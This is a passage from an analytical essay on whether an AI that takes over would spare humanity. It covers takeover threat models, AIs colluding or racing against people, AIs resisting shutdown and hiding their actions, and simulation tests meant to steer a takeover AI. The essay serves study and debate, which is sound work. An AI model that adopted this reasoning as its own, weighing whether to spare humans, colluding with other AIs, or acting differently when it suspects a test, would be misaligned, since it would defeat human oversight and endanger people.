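Impatience could matter more than either. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, a month's delay reduces the value of everything the AI will do later by 1 − 0.99^(1/12), or about one part in 1,200. That is 50 million times the one part in 60 billion that Ord calculates for the lost galaxies. A month's delay would reduce that value by less than a billionth only if the AI discounted the future by less than about one part in 80 million a year. Christiano's estimate of c therefore assumes an extremely patient AI, and a faint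 preference would not save people from an AI as impatient as most humans.

The AI might also neglect people because it has too many other small priorities. If it had a billion causes that each deserved a billionth of its resources, it would have nothing left for its main goals, so it would have to drop some of those causes. Similarly, people often sincerely support a charity but never get round to giving.

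An AI carrying out a plan with many steps has repeated chances to reconsider. Suppose it has to decide 1,000 separate times not to use Earth's resources for something it likes better, and each time it has a 99% chance of keeping to the plan. If each decision is independent, the chance that it keeps to the plan every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A capable planner could avoid this problem by deciding once, early on, and handing the protection of people to systems that don't reconsider it. But most of the sacrifice involved in sparing people also comes early, when industry is about to overheat the planet, so the AI's preference for sparing them has to guide its decisions by then.

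### Care that something else could satisfy

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares people to horses, which survived the loss of their economic usefulness because some people enjoy having them around. He grants that an AI that enjoyed having people around would keep them, but only if it liked them more than any puppets it could make from the same atoms. He expects an AI with weak preferences about humans to end up with some improved imitation of them, which he doesn't count as survival.

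Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, suggested that an AI based on a language model might prefer imitation minds that are much better than people at producing internet text. Curiosity leads to the same problem. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human. If an AI valued people as history, it could keep their brains "in amber" or store a digital record of how their atoms were arranged.

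Christiano answers that people who are kind to cows care a little about what actual cows want, rather than just liking cow-shaped things. An AI that cared about existing people in this way would want them to have what they want, and a human-like substitute would not satisfy it. So the objection applies only to an AI that wants the world to contain something human-like.

Habryka doubted that the second kind of care would last. He said a person from an earlier age might be shocked that future humans would do nothing for the gods in the sky, when those humans had stopped thinking of the world in terms of gods. A superintelligence might find the idea of "existing weak beings" similarly confused. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the same reasoning would lead humans, on reflection, to wipe out humanity and use its resources for something else, which he found implausible. I'd judge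 this less by analogy than by what the AI's training rewarded, which no one can yet determine by examining a model.

### Care that harms

On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." They mostly doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever ideas appear in its training text, because they suspect that this is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure. For the sake of argument, though, they suppose that an AI would spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want".

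They expect the AI's other preferences to distort its care for people. People who love nature would still like to get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. Caring a little about people could also mean many things. An AI might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s, or steer their development towards its own strange tastes. It might count nearly all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. It might digitise everyone and leave them alone, so that the first to master the simulation became permanent dictators. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that the AI simply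 kills everyone.

Christiano thinks they overstate how narrow the target is. An ordinary person who tried to help some creatures, and found that they hated the help, would try something else. Asking people whether they want to be rewired takes no deep philosophy. Soares worried that people might agree to each step of a process and end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start. But the exchange also moved him towards thinking there is at least a one in 1,000 chance that an AI with random goals would keep existing people alive but warp them in some direction.

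In most of the website's examples, someone survives. The examples are good reasons to doubt that an AI that cares a little about people would give them good lives, but weaker reasons to expect extinction.

An AI could also dislike people. One commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness in its motives wouldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in watching its enemies suffer. Christiano thinks spite is much less likely in AIs than in humans because it brings an AI no benefit during training. The commenter suggested that spite might develop if developers train AIs to compete with one another or try to teach them a sense of justice that includes punishment. Redwood Research thinks it unlikely but possible that an AI would actively want to kill people.

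An AI's plans for Earth may be a greater danger to people than hatred of them. An AI might want to make Earth as beautiful as possible, maximise its economic output, or protect its ecosystem from human damage. Slight preferences like these are at least as plausible as a slight preference for leaving Earth alone. Redwood Research answers that an AI could do almost anything to Earth and still keep people alive somewhere else with few extra resources. That works if the AI also wants them alive and its plan doesn't require their absence.

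### What spared people would have

In the best outcome, Earth stays much as it is, with its climate and sunlight preserved. An AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as well as people would have more reason to choose this, but would also have far more to protect. An AI that valued only people might shelter them instead. In a scenario Redwood Research describes, the AI expands at full speed until it can build shelters, pauses while it moves people into them, and then resumes expanding. Once it has spread into space, it could give them a whole star.

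An AI could also offer people a choice between a cramped shelter and a comfortable existence as uploads. Many might choose to be uploaded, but their consent would hardly be free if the AI had arranged the choice. If it scanned people and never ran the uploads, they would be dead for all practical purposes.

Once the AI has a Dyson swarm, even slight care for people would involve a surprisingly large amount of energy. The table shows various amounts of power divided among 8 billion people.

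| Source of power | Total in terawatts | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Energy that human bodies run on | 0.8 | 100 watts |
| Present world energy use | 20 | 2.5 kilowatts |
| Light to grow everyone's food, at 1% efficiency | 80 | 10 kilowatts |
| A trillionth of the Sun's output | 380 | 48 kilowatts |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 173,000 | 22 megawatts |
| A billionth of the Sun's output | 380,000 | 48 megawatts |

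A trillionth of one star's output would give each person about 19 times as much energy as people use now. So an AI that gave people a fixed share to use as they liked could make them rich while losing almost nothing.

An AI that cares a little about people might want only that they exist. Bare subsistence would fully satisfy that preference, so the AI would have no reason to provide more, however wealthy it became. Whether slight care gets people more than subsistence therefore depends on what the AI cares about. An AI that cared strongly about the number of living humans might keep them worse off than one that cared only slightly about their wishes.

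A fixed share also has to support everyone born later. If 8 billion people received a trillionth of the Sun's output and their number grew by 1% a year, they would reach 38 billion after about 160 years, and growing their food would take all of that light. Birth rates are falling in much of the world, so this may never happen. But people who live for centuries, or uploads who can copy themselves, could reach the limit faster. Soares imagines even the good version of this future as small and ultimately childless.

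Wealth would not make people free either. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that being kept as pets would be a disaster even with the kindest owners. He draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere with their choices without regard to their interests, even if that never happens. This is close to what Bales calls domination. The argument applies equally to people on a preserved Earth and people in a shelter, because both would live there only as long as the AI wanted them to.

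## Outsiders who would pay for human survival

An AI indifferent to people might still spare them in return for a reward. People on Earth would have little to offer an AI that had taken over, and they couldn't hold it to an earlier promise. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have no practical reason to keep its word once nobody could punish it. So the reward would have to come from outsiders who have their own resources and could withhold the reward if the AI killed everyone.

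Aliens that the AI meets might want to buy people, or records of them. A civilisation that it will never meet might also reward it for sparing people, if each side can predict what the other will do. Philosophers call this *acausal trade*, because neither side's actions cause the other's. Or the AI might suspect that its world is a simulation, built by a civilisation that kept control of its own AI and rewards other AIs for sparing people.

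### Selling people to aliens

In the simplest deal, the AI could scan people's brains, store the data and offer it for sale to any aliens it met. At a petabyte (a million billion bytes) per brain, scans of 8 billion people would fill 8 × 10²⁴ bytes, a small amount of storage for an AI with a Dyson swarm.

The payment would come very late, though. In his 2024 essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi makes a detailed case that outsiders could save people. But he reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since Earth would otherwise belong to them already. If the AI and the aliens both expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by only a millionth a year would value a payment that far off at less than a billion-trillionth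 of its size.

A sale would also do little for living people. Storing scans is much easier than keeping people alive for 50 million years, so the AI could kill everyone and sell the scans, from which the buyers could rebuild people.

### Trading by prediction

Suppose humanity keeps control of its AI in one world and loses it in another. These might be distant parts of a vast universe, or branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome of a quantum event happens somewhere. The humans who kept control own billions of galaxies and would gladly give up ten planets to save an Earth. The AI in the other world, to use a standard example, wants only paperclips and doesn't care where they are. If it leaves Earth alone and the humans who kept control turn ten of their planets into paperclips, both sides get more of what they want.

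The two sides can't talk or sign a contract, but the winners could use their superintelligence to work out what kinds of AI might take over elsewhere and which of those would spare people. They could then make paperclips only on behalf of those AIs. An AI that realised this would have a reason to spare people.

Whether the AI acts on that reason depends on its *decision theory*, the rule by which it turns beliefs and goals into choices. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. Nothing the AI does to Earth can affect the other world, so an AI following this rule would take Earth. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows whichever policy works out best overall, given that others may predict its policy. Such an AI would spare people if the payment were large enough.

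In a comment on Matolcsi's essay, Greenblatt described a version that works like insurance. Three civilisations each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to AI, and none can tell in advance whether it will. They agree that any civilisation that keeps control will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on saving the others. The deal cuts each one's chance of dying out from 50% to 12.5%, because they die out only if all three lose control.

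Soares compared humanity in such a scheme to a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit who wants to join a cancer insurance pool. Civilisations that can see they are competent have no reason to insure reckless ones. He also expects failures to be correlated, and if all three civilisations in the example succeeded or failed together, the deal would be worth nothing. Greenblatt replies to the first point that every civilisation would want to join before finding out how competent it is. This requires the competent civilisations to honour an agreement they would have made in ignorance. Updateless decision theory recommends doing so, but many ordinary agents would refuse.

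### The simulation argument

An AI that ignores worlds it can't affect might still care whether its own world is real. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested using this to protect people, and Bostrom later discussed the idea as "anthropic capture".

In Matolcsi's version, a civilisation that has kept control of its AI simulates many societies on the verge of building one. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over the world. If they weren't convincing enough, the civilisation could use real planets with a faked sky. When an AI takes over in one of these worlds, the civilisation watches what it does. To pass, the AI has to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, avoid harming people, and rewrite its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is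 real. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, while one that fails can expect at most a server to run on.

An AI that really has taken over can't tell whether it is in a simulation, and if successful civilisations run many tests, most AIs in its apparent position are. Sparing people loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if it isn't, so sparing them is worthwhile if the chance of a test is more than one in 11. The AI may become confident that its world is real as it spreads through space, because nobody would bother to simulate so much for a test, but by then it will have rewritten itself to leave people alone.

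The argument is stronger for an AI that mainly wants to survive, because one more planet would add almost nothing to its safety, while failing a test might end its existence. One participant in the debate gives a young AI a 10% chance of being in a simulation and a 10% chance of meeting aliens. In each case, he or she gives a one in ten chance that sparing people affects whether the AI is destroyed. Killing everyone would then add about 2 percentage points to the AI's risk of destruction. These numbers are guesses, but an AI concerned with its survival would have a reason to spare people even if that total were a thousand times too high.

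### How large the reward has to be

Ten planets would not be enough if sparing people delayed the AI's expansion, because even a month's delay loses more than ten billion stars. The reward has to be a share of everything the AI could otherwise own. Let p be the chance that the AI is in a test, r the share it would receive for passing, and c the cost of sparing. The AI does better by sparing people if

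p × r > c.

If the chance of a test is one in 100 and the reward is a millionth, the left side is one part in 100 million, which is ten times a cost of a billionth. The table shows how likely a test would have to be for the same reward to cover other costs.

| Cost of sparing people | Share of the AI's resources | Chance of a test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Christiano's range | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
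| High end of Christiano's range | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Matolcsi's upper limit for a year's delay | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |
| A month's delay, if the AI discounts the future by 1% a year | 1 in 1,200 | No chance is high enough |

An AI as impatient as the one in the last row would need a reward of about 8% of its resources, even with a one in 100 chance of a test.

Greenblatt arrives at the same one part in 100 million without any simulations. He supposes that species like humanity end up with about 1% of all resources and would use a millionth of their share to save others from AI. Nobody has evidence for either figure.

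Soares pointed out that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose humanity keeps control in only one world in a billion but runs a trillion simulations there. The AI would then be in a simulation about 999 times out of 1,000. But even if the humans who kept control turned their whole universe into paperclips, the AI would gain far less than it would by keeping the universes in all the worlds where it won. For such an AI, p should stand for how common the worlds that offer a reward are, and r for the total share they give. It would still accept a small total reward, because it would give up even less by sparing Earth. Matolcsi agrees about this kind of AI, but thinks the first AI to take over may reason more as people do and worry about being in a simulation.

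### Whether anyone would pay

Soares criticised weaker versions of these ideas in an earlier essay on decision theory. He argued that people today could not fool a superintelligence with their own simulations. Nor could they promise to reward it from the half of the universe it had given them, since it could simply keep everything. Matolcsi accepts both points, but asks for only one planet and has worlds that kept control of their AI provide the reward. Soares also doubted that any simulators would reward an AI for sparing people rather than for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a species like humanity are the most likely to simulate Earth at the moment AI takes over.

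Soares mainly doubted that enough worlds could pay. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of keeping control without believing that 20% of similar worlds will keep it. The problem may be so hard that nearly all of them fail, or so easy that nearly all succeed, and nobody yet knows which. If this world fails and would have needed 75 lucky coin flips to succeed, only one similar world in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², succeeds. That is roughly the number of stars Ord thinks are within reach, so even if the successful worlds spent everything they had, they could offer at most about one star for each failed world.

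Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that small accidents change history by much more than this. Quantum chance affects which people are born, including Soares. If his work lowers the risk of a takeover by even one part in 10 billion, a few coin flips before his birth changed the risk by at least that much, which is vastly more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 coin flips would very likely be enough for success if they were made 50 years ago. But the earlier a world diverged from this one, the less reason its survivors have to care about the people here in particular, and the more lost worlds they have to help.

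The winners also need to know what the AI wants. The AI that killed everyone in another world might have wanted paperclips, or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi proposes that the winners sample from the goals that such AIs tend to have. If one such AI in a thousand wants obelisks, the winners make obelisks in one case out of a thousand, so each kind of AI gets what it wants in proportion to its numbers. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew his objection on this point. He accepted that the share of outsiders who would make such a trade is not vanishingly small, though he still thinks it more likely that the AI would sell people to nearby aliens.

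The winners might not want to make this trade. For every Earth saved elsewhere, they would give up several planets on which people could have lived, so anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should refuse. They could also recreate in their own world the people who died elsewhere, which would avoid dealing with an AI but leave the originals dead. Matolcsi answers that the scheme needs only a few supporters. If the winners divided the universe equally among 8 billion people, 80 of them would together own one part in 100 million, his upper limit for the share lost to a year's delay.

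Those 80 would have to keep a promise made when they were afraid. One commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend all future wealth on comic books, which most adults would ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a promise to spend one part in 100 million that way. Another commenter pointed out that a young AI could not know whether the winners would keep their word, and so might put the chance at one half, which would only halve p.

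An AI that had already won could also run simulations in which it rewarded young AIs for ignoring people. Matolcsi thinks it would struggle to outbid humanity's descendants, because they care about Earth in particular and would give ten planets for it, which an AI that values all planets equally would not do.

The more basic weakness is that the AI might not reason this way. Matolcsi imagines an AI that refuses to give up a tangible planet for simulators it has never seen, and notes that shrewd people often dismiss such arguments. An AI that accepted them might be easy to exploit, because anyone could promise it vast rewards from outside its world. Sparing people also requires the largest sacrifice just after the takeover, when the AI is least able to predict what distant civilisations would do.

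### Outsiders who want something else

The same reasoning applies to buyers who wish people harm. Aliens might want human minds for experiments or rituals, and they could offer the AI more than friendly buyers would. Greenblatt points out that scans are easy to copy, so a hostile buyer need not outbid a friendly one. For the same reason, a friendly buyer could not stop others from buying copies. An AI that thought it was in a simulation might likewise try to please simulators who want something other than human survival.

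Making binding promises to distant agents may also give others a reason to threaten whoever makes them. One commenter therefore advised Matolcsi against committing to the scheme, and he settled for a weaker promise to support it if nobody finds a serious new objection. He also rejects threatening the AI. On Soares's account, a sensible AI would ignore threats because giving in to them invites more, and Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it existed. Without threats, the scheme may not work on an AI that wants something monstrous, such as to torture people, because no decent civilisation could give it what it wanted and it might conclude that it had nothing to gain by sparing anyone.

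### Whether the argument invites carelessness

Outsiders can rescue people only if some civilisations keep control of their AI. If none do, nobody can offer anything in exchange for human survival, and the more often civilisations succeed, the more they can offer on behalf of the others. One commenter described such trades as a multiplier on success that gives no independent reason for hope. Some critics worry that people who expect to be rescued will do less to prevent a takeover. Matolcsi agrees that prevention comes first, since a rescue would save only Earth and humanity would still lose the rest of the reachable universe. A rescue also wouldn't protect people during the takeover. An AI might lose some of its reward for destroying a country, but that would matter little to it if destroying the country made victory more likely.

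The two sides disagree more about what to tell the public. Matolcsi thinks the argument is a strong reason not to put the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%. Soares is willing to add that aliens might buy people's minds, but objects to having to say so every time. He compares it to having to add, whenever he advises people to wear a seatbelt, that death in a car crash might be impossible if some exotic theory of immortality is true.

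### What the payment would buy

Matolcsi lists what he would offer for different ways of treating people. His figures are for the version in which the AI gives up only a planet by sparing people.

| What the AI does | Reward in planets |
|---|---|
| Leaves people free on Earth | 10, less a deduction for each person killed in the takeover |
| Also improves Earth in ways its inhabitants accept | Up to 10 more |
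| Kills many people but permanently leaves some alive and free | 2 |
| Kills everyone's bodies but runs their minds as conscious uploads | 2 |

He expects the AI to guess roughly what its simulators want, as it learned to do in training. But an AI that cared only about the reward would weigh each option's expected reward against the resources it takes. Suppose the full reward is a millionth of the AI's resources and keeping only uploads earns a fifth of that, while protecting Earth takes a billionth of its resources and keeping uploads takes a trillionth. If the chance of a test is above about one in 800, the AI does best by protecting Earth. If the chance is between about one in 200,000 and one in 800, it does best by killing everyone's bodies and keeping the uploads.

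A shelter would fall between these. One proposal is a space station with an apartment for everyone, built from about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, which is a billionth of Earth's volume and 125 cubic metres per person. Aliens who bought people out of curiosity might prefer a zoo, and would have no reason to let its inhabitants leave. An AI that only expected a buyer some day could instead keep the scans in storage, and never run them if no buyer came.

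## Several AIs racing one another for resources

Most of the reasons for sparing people described so far work only because an AI without rivals loses almost nothing by waiting a month. But if people lose power to several AIs, none of which can overpower the others, an AI that waits a month could lose much of its share of resources.

Christiano thinks competition between AIs for resources is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that a single AI that gets a couple of days ahead of the others can end up with a much larger share of resources, even though AI society as a whole gains almost nothing in the long run by expanding that much sooner. AIs at war might also need to seize resources from people quickly to win.

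### What a delay does to a competitor

Suppose two equal AIs double their industry every month until they run out of resources to claim. If neither waits, each ends up with half. If one pauses for a month to keep Earth livable, it stays one doubling behind, so its industry is half the size of its rival's when the resources run out. It ends up with a third of the resources and its rival with two thirds.

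More generally, if industry doubles every D, an AI that pauses for a time t ends up with a share of 1 / (1 + 2^(t/D)). The table compares this with what a sole ruler loses at Ord's rate.

| Delay | Loss to a sole ruler | Final share if industry doubles yearly | If it doubles monthly | If it doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | 49.95% | 49.4% | 47.5% |
| Three days | 1 part in 600 billion | 49.9% | 48.3% | 42.6% |
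| One month | 1 part in 60 billion | 48.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Faster growth makes each day more valuable, but it might also shorten the delay that people need. Christiano thinks that on MIRI's view of how fast AI would develop, protecting Earth would take hours or days rather than a month. The competitor's loss depends on how many doublings it misses, and missing one reduces its share from a half to a third, however long a doubling takes.

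The example may understate the penalty for leaving late in space. If both AIs send out spacecraft that travel at the same speed, those that leave a month earlier arrive first everywhere, and the late AI gets only what the first one leaves unclaimed.

Soares doubts that such a race would happen, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that rivals could often catch up, since it usually takes less time to develop a defence against a dominant power than to become one. The United States had the atomic bomb before the Soviet Union but did not gain control of the world. Nobody knows whether AIs would be as evenly matched as those two countries were.

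### Why slight care may not be enough

If both AIs are indifferent to people, they race, and people die as they would under a single indifferent AI. The case is harder if both AIs would slightly prefer people to live. Suppose Earth stays livable only if both wait a month.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | Half each, and people can survive | A gets a third, B gets two thirds, and people die |
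| **A races** | A gets two thirds, B gets a third, and people die | Half each, and people die |

A gets more by racing whether B waits or races. The same is true for B, so both race and people die. If both had waited, each would have got half of nearly everything, and people would have lived. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Even if A were certain that B would wait, A would wait only if it valued human survival at more than a sixth of all resources, because racing would raise its share from a half to two thirds. A sole ruler would have to value survival at only one part in 60 billion, so having a rival makes the threshold about ten billion times higher. If A expects B to race, waiting saves nobody, however much A cares about human survival. Even if A kept its factories off Earth, B's next doubling would replace the missing heat within a month.

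Restraint becomes harder as more AIs compete, because a single one can ruin the planet. Redwood Research points out that some AIs might not want to expand quickly, but rapid expansion would happen anyway if others wanted it, unless the AIs coordinated or the reluctant ones fought to stop it.

A shelter would partly solve this problem, because A could build one without B's cooperation, as long as B didn't attack it. If A put 1% of its output into a shelter for a month instead of into growth, its final share would fall from 50% to about 49.8%. That loss is small by human standards, but more than 1,000 times what an AI would accept if it valued people at a millionth of everything.

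### Experiments with a shared resource

Experiments with current AI agents give some idea of whether they limit their use of a shared resource without being told to. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same language model manage four electricity users who also generated some of their own power. Together the users needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from a shared reserve. The reserve could hold 60 kWh, started half full, and refilled fastest at that level. The researchers varied the refill rate.

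The instructions told each agent to keep its own supply going. They warned that heavy use could leave less for everyone later, but didn't ask the agents to cooperate. An agent could switch off some of its demand or contribute spare power, but couldn't communicate with the others or see what they had done. The researchers ran each setting ten times for each of three models, with 24 rounds per run. The table shows how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it refills fastest.

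| Fastest possible refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

In the scarcest setting, the reserve was almost empty in 29 of 30 runs, and the agents themselves suffered the shortage in the later rounds. When the models reasoned for longer, Gemini's shortfall dropped to 10%, but the other two models did not improve.

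The researchers also calculated what ideal agents would have done. A single planner acting for all four would have preserved the reserve, and so would four selfish agents that valued each round's rewards 95% as much as the previous round's. At 90%, selfish agents would have drained it much as the models did. So selfishness alone doesn't explain the result, which might reflect poor planning rather than impatience.

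Patience would not protect people in the same way in an industrial race. The agents in the experiment needed the reserve later, but AIs would not need a livable Earth, and a patient AI would care more about a permanent loss of share. The experiment was also harder on the agents than a real race might be, because they could not make agreements. They were identical copies of fairly small models, and none of them could turn an early lead into faster growth.

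Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that ran on much smaller and older language models. Each round, every agent either tried to use a resource or held back, and the resource had room for one to six of them, depending on the setting. Johnson ran each setting 20 times, for 500 rounds each time. Agents that learned from experience and formed groups overloaded the resource more often than agents that chose at random when there was room for fewer than about half of them, and less often when there was more room.

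When the resource had room for only one agent, the groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson reports that some agents still won 84.2% of the time, but the scoring also counted holding back during an overload as a win. Most of those wins brought the agent nothing, because an agent could get the resource only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with three or four agents. Larger commercial models caused overloads 72.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for smaller ones. Random choices would have caused overloads 26% to 31% of the time in two of the set-ups. They did not fully control the comparison between large and small models, and some of the large ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are now old.

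These games show that capable agents can damage something they share without meaning to, but they provide little evidence about AIs that can negotiate. *Worse Together* (2026) found that agents serving separate users often did worse than a single coordinator, and that appointing a team lead could restore performance in controlled settings. Rival AIs would have to create such a coordinator themselves.

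### Whether the AIs could make a deal

The AIs could avoid the dilemma by agreeing to wait, if they could trust one another to keep the agreement. If they all waited a month, each would lose no larger a fraction than a sole ruler would. An AI that cared about people could therefore offer a patient rival that was indifferent to people a billionth of all resources to join, more than 50 times what the rival would lose by waiting.

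Monitoring alone would not make the agreement hold. Suppose A breaks it, and B notices a day later and starts racing too. A stays a day ahead permanently and ends up with 50.6% instead of 50%. That gain is nearly 6,000 times a millionth of everything, so an AI that cared only slightly about people would still cheat. For the agreement to hold, the AIs would have to be able to take back a cheater's gains or bind themselves in advance.

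DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, considers how AIs might make binding commitments. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. In the model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Each can make commitments that the other can verify, for example by delegating the decision to a successor with fixed goals. Each adopts a *program*, a procedure that decides what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails, and that can respond to the other's program. Alice's program might demand everything if Bob's would provably give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

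Conditional commitments could solve the dilemma. DiGiovanni notes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that an AI could commit to cooperate if and only if the other had committed to the same strategy. In the race, each AI would then wait only if the other had to wait too.

The ability to make binding commitments could also start a war, because the AIs must agree on how to divide resources they are not yet using. If two AIs cannot immediately verify each other's commitments, both may lock in a demand for 60% of those resources and find out too late that the demands are incompatible. Waiting to hear the other's demand first would avoid this, but it would also invite the other to demand more. DiGiovanni does not assume that advanced AIs would predict one another well enough to avoid such clashes.

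One remedy is for the AIs to agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. That would protect people who might otherwise die in the fighting, and one of DiGiovanni's examples is a war between AIs that wipes out humanity. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that agents who are transparent enough to each other each have an incentive to avoid disastrous failures. Under the strategies they describe, each party gets at least as much as in the peaceful deal it likes least.

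That guarantee covers only the parties to the bargain. DiGiovanni's model has two AIs and no humans. People could hardly take part on equal terms, since they can't open their minds for inspection or rewrite them to make a promise binding. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superintelligences could reach agreements by predicting one another in detail, and that "humans can't get to the negotiation table" because they can't make such predictions. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that several AIs might divide up the universe and forget to include humanity.

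People could still benefit from a deal if one of the AIs asked for their survival. With more AIs, at least one is more likely to ask, and the others would lose very little by agreeing. But at least one is also more likely to refuse, or to want to use Earth in a way that people could not survive.

### Whether rivals would protect people

Wu argues that people are safer with several AIs than with one. Even in the worst case, in which AIs enslave people and later stop needing them, Wu considers extinction much less likely when no AI can control the others. One AI might stop another from exterminating people because it expected its rival to gain more from it. The AIs might also be too busy fighting each other to attack people. People could ally with the AIs that support them, and AIs and people could agree on rules in advance and punish any AI that broke them. People who were free to move might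 also flee to a less harsh AI.

In an industrial race, people would die without a deliberate attack, from the heat of factories that every AI builds for its own reasons. Rivals would protect people only by stopping one another from building on Earth. Each would like to hold the others back, but the surest way not to fall behind is to build faster, so rivalry makes the danger worse. Redwood Research adds that with many rogue AIs, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from killing people on a huge scale, for instance with a pandemic.

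Alliances between people and an AI are most promising early in the race. If people's support doubled an AI's industry at the start, its final share would rise from a half to two thirds. After a year of monthly doublings, the same support would increase its industry by only about one part in 4,000. Redwood Research thinks that an AI might spare people for a transitional period to keep them as allies, but that once they had nothing more to offer, it would need another reason to keep sparing them.

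An AI might keep its promises to its human allies because betraying them could make it look untrustworthy to other AIs. DiGiovanni's model leaves this out because it has only two parties. The argument is fairly strong if AIs judge one another by past conduct. It is weaker if they can verify one another's commitments directly, or if they see promises to people as separate from promises to other AIs.

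Another commenter on Soares's essay expects competing AIs to work together to disempower people, because colonial powers did something similar while constantly fighting one another. Even members of the same conquistador expedition fought among themselves. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) describes how Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force by allying with its discontented subject peoples, who then came under Spanish rule themselves.

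Rivalry between stronger powers protected some peoples for a time. In north-eastern America, the Iroquois Confederacy kept much of its independence for decades by balancing Britain against France, but it lost much of that leverage when Britain won the war between them in 1763. This suggests that people could benefit from a rivalry between AIs as long as neither side won and both had a use for human help.

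The comparison with colonisation is better evidence that people would lose power than that they would die out. Many colonised peoples suffered mass death, but most survived, partly because colonial powers often wanted their labour or trade. Colonists also needed the same air, water and climate as the people whose land they took, but AIs would not need them.

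## A war between people and AIs

AIs that have already won can ignore what people want. Before that point, they might be strong enough to fight people for control but too weak to win at once, so people would still have something to bargain with. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers whether the two sides would make a deal or fight.

The AIs in Goldstein's argument have goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. Current systems seem to fall below this range. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so,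 they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

AIs would also have to act together. Goldstein suggests they might begin with strikes against the companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits them all, and eventually pay for a police force to protect one another. They could fight without a state of their own. Most wars today are civil wars, and Goldstein thinks AIs might start one in a country that treated them as slaves.

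### Why a deal should beat fighting

Goldstein builds on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asks what stops two sides from agreeing on a division instead of going to war. Both would be better off with an agreement, because war destroys things they both want.

Suppose people and AIs are competing for everything of value, and set its total to 1. People would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to people and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the AIs. Both sides would do better with any split that gives people between 0.5 and 0.7 than with a war. In general, if side A wins with probability p and the two sides lose c_A and c_B in the fighting, both prefer any split that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*.

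Costs here are measured relative to what the winner gains, so an AI that expected victory to bring it billions of galaxies would count the damage from a war as tiny. If the cost of war were only 0.001 for each side, the range would shrink to between 0.599 and 0.601, and a small misjudgement could rule out a deal. People have much more to lose, because a war might kill them. If the cost were 0.5 for people and 0.1 for the AIs, any share between 0.1 and 0.7 would be better for people than fighting, so fear of war would make them accept much worse terms.

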